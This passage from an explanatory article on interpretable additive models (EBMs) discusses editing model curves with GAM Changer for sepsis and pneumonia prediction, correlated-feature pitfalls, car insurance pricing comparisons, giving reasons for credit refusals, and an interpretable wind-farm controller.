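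*Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the research, linked the creatinine pattern to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. The main text of the 2025 article omits this figure. Earlier treatment would prevent those deaths only if it worked for moderately ill patients and its own risks were small enough. Lengerich and colleagues say that prospective studies are needed to establish the causal link, so the curves support testing a lower threshold but don't justify adopting one.

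### Editing curves with GAM Changer

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors repair a model's curves without writing code. It runs in a web browser and displays one curve at a time. The user selects part of the curve and can drag it up or down, level it, draw a straight line across it, force it to rise or fall steadily, or remove its effect. The tool recalculates the model's accuracy after every edit and keeps a history, so the user can undo any change.

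A doctor on the team used it on a model that predicts whether a child should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data covered 26,564 children at a large hospital, and the model had an AUC of 0.865. These were some of the edits:

| Feature | Suspicious pattern | Edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body temperature | Peak in risk near 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
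| Body temperature | Dip between 103 and 104°F | Levelled |
| Breathing rate | Lower risk at extremely low rates | Levelled |
| Systolic blood pressure | Lower risk at extremely low readings | Levelled at the higher risk |

Some of the extreme blood-pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the doctor still preferred to give them a high risk because missing a child with sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do more harm there. An edit can therefore depend on how much harm different mistakes do, as well as on medical facts.

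The recorded outcome was whether a child *received* treatment for sepsis, so the model's curves partly reflect the decisions of earlier doctors. A model that predicts those decisions very accurately could still repeat the doctors' mistakes.

The team also edited the pneumonia model, whose risk curve fell sharply after age 100, probably because there were so few patients that old. They raised that part of the curve to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the edit affected 28 people and made two correct predictions wrong, reducing overall accuracy by 0.0004. Even if all 28 predictions had become wrong, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 0.0056, so the tool also measures accuracy for the affected patients alone.

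### How an edit can go wrong when features are correlated

Editing one curve leaves the others unchanged, although the program fitted them all to work together. Suppose two features are nearly identical. For patients with high values, one contributes +2.0 and the other −1.8, for a combined effect of only +0.2. A doctor who finds the negative contribution implausible and deletes it raises these patients' scores by 1.8. This multiplies their predicted odds by about six, even though each curve may now look more sensible.

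Refitting the other curves would make the predictions agree with the data again, but related features could then absorb the effect that the doctor had removed.

When a user selects part of a curve in GAM Changer, the tool compares the affected patients with all patients on every feature and lists the features with the largest differences first. For the edit to the pneumonia age curve, the list showed that an unusually large share of the affected patients were women. The user can see from the list who the edit will affect and which features are related, but still has to work out whether another curve was compensating for the one they want to change.

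Wang and colleagues tested the tool with seven data scientists who already built GAMs at work. All seven had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own models, and they liked the tool. Reports from deployed models are rare, but one participant said that forcing curves to be monotone and removing small bumps had improved accuracy in deployment. The paper gives no figures for this improvement.

The study didn't measure whether the participants' edits made predictions better. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't stop someone from adding a harmful bias or manipulating a model on purpose. They wrote that a large hospital would adapt the edited sepsis model for use, but don't report what happened to patients.

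### Car insurance

An insurer usually predicts how often a customer will claim and how much each claim will cost, then multiplies the two. Krúpová and colleagues compared ten models on both tasks, using French data on accidental damage cover from 2012 to 2021. The models used eight features for each task, such as the driver's age, the price class of the vehicle and the driver's no-claims record. They were trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest.

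The table shows seven of the models, and the other three have errors within the same ranges. Deviance measures error in a way suited to claim counts and amounts. RMSE is the root mean squared error of the predicted claim cost. Lower values are better for both.

| Model | Claim cost, deviance | Claim cost, RMSE | Claim frequency, deviance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear model built from the EBM | 0.7364 | 2,011 | 0.3339 |
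| Spline GAM | 0.7365 | 2,012 | 0.3337 |
| Component-wise boosting | 0.7353 | 2,010 | 0.3303 |
| Neural additive model | 0.7447 | 2,023 | 0.3349 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.7356 | 2,010 | 0.3337 |
| EBM with pairs | 0.7318 | 2,004 | 0.3336 |
| XGBoost | 0.7332 | 2,006 | 0.3338 |

The EBM with pairs had the lowest deviance for claim cost, but the differences were tiny. Predicting the average cost for everyone gives a deviance of 0.8029, which the EBM reduced by 8.9% and XGBoost by 8.7%. As with credit card default, little of the outcome is predictable from the data.

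The paper's significance tests don't fit these figures well. They favour the EBM without pairs over XGBoost for claim cost, although XGBoost had the lower error. The errors are the better guide, and they indicate only that the leading models are about equally accurate.

After tuning, the XGBoost model for claim frequency used trees with a depth of two, so it could also be rewritten as curves and heatmaps. Its equal accuracy therefore does not show how much accuracy is lost by leaving out interactions among three or more features.

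Insurers already use linear models like the one in the first row. Krúpová and colleagues built it by grouping values with similar heights on the EBM's curves and treating each group as a category. It came within 1% of the EBM with pairs on both tasks. An insurer could therefore use an EBM to design its price categories and keep its existing type of model. The comparison didn't include a linear model that an actuary had designed without the EBM, so it doesn't show how much an insurer would gain by adopting either approach.

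Insurers also need predictions to be right on average at each price level, or some customers will subsidise others. All the models except the neural additive model passed a test of this for claim cost, but all of them failed it for claim frequency, so readable curves didn't prevent the error. They failed mainly because their predictions were unreliable for the small group of customers with the highest predicted frequencies.

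The study was retrospective and includes no results from an insurer using the model to set prices. Customers might well have left or joined in response to new prices.

### Lending and the duty to give reasons

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down a credit application to state its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the official commentary, the lender must disclose the actual reasons, even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness.

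In the GAM Changer study, two data scientists who worked in finance said they had to remove strange patterns from their models because they would otherwise have to explain them to applicants. One of them mentioned phone calls in which applicants demand an explanation on the spot.

The practice model in that study, which predicted whether borrowers would repay, had such a pattern. Its curve for debt gave people with almost no debt a lower score than people with a little. Five of the seven participants found this plausible, since people without debt may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five levelled the curve anyway, one of them because they thought people should not be penalised for having no debt. Another refused to change it without asking finance experts.

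An additive model makes it easy to find the reasons for a refusal, because each contribution is already a number of points. The commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the main reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average of all applicants. Another is to compare them with applicants who only just passed. Here is an invented example, in which negative contributions make approval less likely:

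| Feature | Applicant's contribution | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debt compared with income | −0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | −0.6 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Length of credit history | −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Income | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 |

Debt is the main reason for the refusal when the applicant is compared with all applicants, with a shortfall of 0.9. If the comparison is only with those who just passed, missed payments come first, with a shortfall of 0.7, compared with 0.4 for debt. The contributions are exact in both cases, but the order of the reasons depends on the comparison group.

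Pairwise terms and correlated features make it harder to identify the main reasons for a low score. If the pairwise term for income and debt, shown as a heatmap, lowers the score, the lender has to decide which of the two to name. If three similar measures of debt each contribute −0.4, missed payments will rank first with a contribution of −0.6, although debt lowered the score by 1.2 in total. Grouping related features before ranking them avoids the second problem.

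The European Union's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, including the system's role.

Neither Regulation B nor the AI Act requires a glass-box model. A lender can use an unrestricted ensemble and calculate the reasons for a refusal with a method such as SHAP, provided those reasons meet the legal standard. But an additive model lets the lender check every possible reason in its curves and heatmaps before refusing anyone.

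### Controlling a wind farm

*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* uses an EBM to imitate a controller that works well but nobody can read. The controller sets the output of a wind farm in the Belgian electricity market, where the farm announces in advance how much power it will supply. If it supplies more or less, it pays or receives a price that depends on whether the whole grid had too much or too little power. The price for each 15-minute period is known only afterwards. The farm can help the grid and lower its own costs by reducing its output at the right moments.

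The researchers first trained a neural network to do this by trial and error in a simulator. They then recorded the network's decisions and fitted an EBM to predict them, which is called policy distillation. The EBM had five inputs, including the latest price estimate and a forecast of the grid's surplus or shortage. It consisted of five curves and all ten possible heatmaps, few enough to review in full.

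Next they removed the effects that an expert could not justify. For example, one curve made the farm keep overproducing if it had already overproduced in the same period. That makes sense if the farm is following a deliberate strategy, but not if the wind was stronger than forecast. They dropped this curve and relied on a heatmap that accounts for the forecast error. The final model had one curve and six heatmaps.

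They also gave more weight to decisions that had earned more money compared with a simple price rule. The table shows the results for the last six months of 2023, in a simulation with real data from a 370-megawatt offshore wind farm:

| Controller | Average cost per megawatt and period | Reduction in cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No control | €3.22 | – |
| Simple price rule | €1.47 | 54% |
| Decision tree with three levels | €0.75 | 77% |
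| Full EBM | €0.36 | 89% |
| EBM after expert pruning | €0.63 | 80% |
| Pruned EBM with weighted decisions | €0.58 | 82% |
| Original neural network | €0.21 | 93% |

The full EBM kept 95% of the neural network's savings, although it reproduced only 61% of the variance in the network's decisions. Many of the decisions it copied badly evidently had little effect on costs. The final model kept 88% of the savings.

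Pruning therefore cost more than the switch to an EBM did. The difference between the full EBM and the final version is €0.22 per megawatt and period, or about €2.9 million a year for the whole farm if the six months were typical. An operator would have to decide whether eight fewer terms and a strategy experts can defend are worth that much.

After expert review, the researchers also kept one pattern that had looked wrong at first. The EBM cut the farm's output more sharply when the price estimate was between −€150 and −€200 per megawatt-hour than when it was even lower. The researchers found in the data that the final price was more likely to be negative when the estimate was in this range. They suspect that other companies react only once the price falls further, and that their combined reaction can then push it back up.

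The controller has not run on a real wind farm. The simulator includes the farm's own effect on prices, but other companies might change their behaviour if the farm used this strategy every day.

### When the glass-box model was worth choosing

Readability was most useful when people planned to act on a model's predictions and its training data reflected the results of earlier actions. The hospital records reflected the treatment patients had received, and an admission system based on the model would have changed who received it. A doctor could see that danger by reading the asthma curve, but not by checking a black-box model's accuracy on old data. Such a review matters less for a model that only forecasts demand and doesn't change how anyone behaves.

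The reviewers also needed to know enough to recognise a mistake, and the model had to be small enough to inspect. The wind-farm and insurance models had five and eight features, whereas the 30-day hospital model had almost 4,000. The loss of accuracy had to be small or acceptable. It was close to zero in the insurance and hospital studies, probably because so much of the outcome was unpredictable. The loss was clear in the wind-farm study, but the researchers could express it in money and compare it with the value of a strategy they could justify.

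These reports are not a fair sample of attempts to use glass-box models, because a team that finds its curves unreadable, or its EBM much less accurate than XGBoost, has less reason to publish. Caruana, who helped develop the EBM, is an author of all the medical papers discussed here. Independent teams might have found fewer successes, though that doesn't make these papers' findings wrong.

Evidence from models in use is much scarcer, and ordinary accuracy figures can't replace it. If a model correctly flags a high-risk patient and treatment saves her, the prediction will look like an error in the records because she survived. Measuring the benefit requires comparing outcomes. For example, a trial could randomly assign some hospitals to use an edited glass-box model and others to use a black-box model with explanations, then count deaths and unnecessary admissions. None of the studies above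 made such a comparison.
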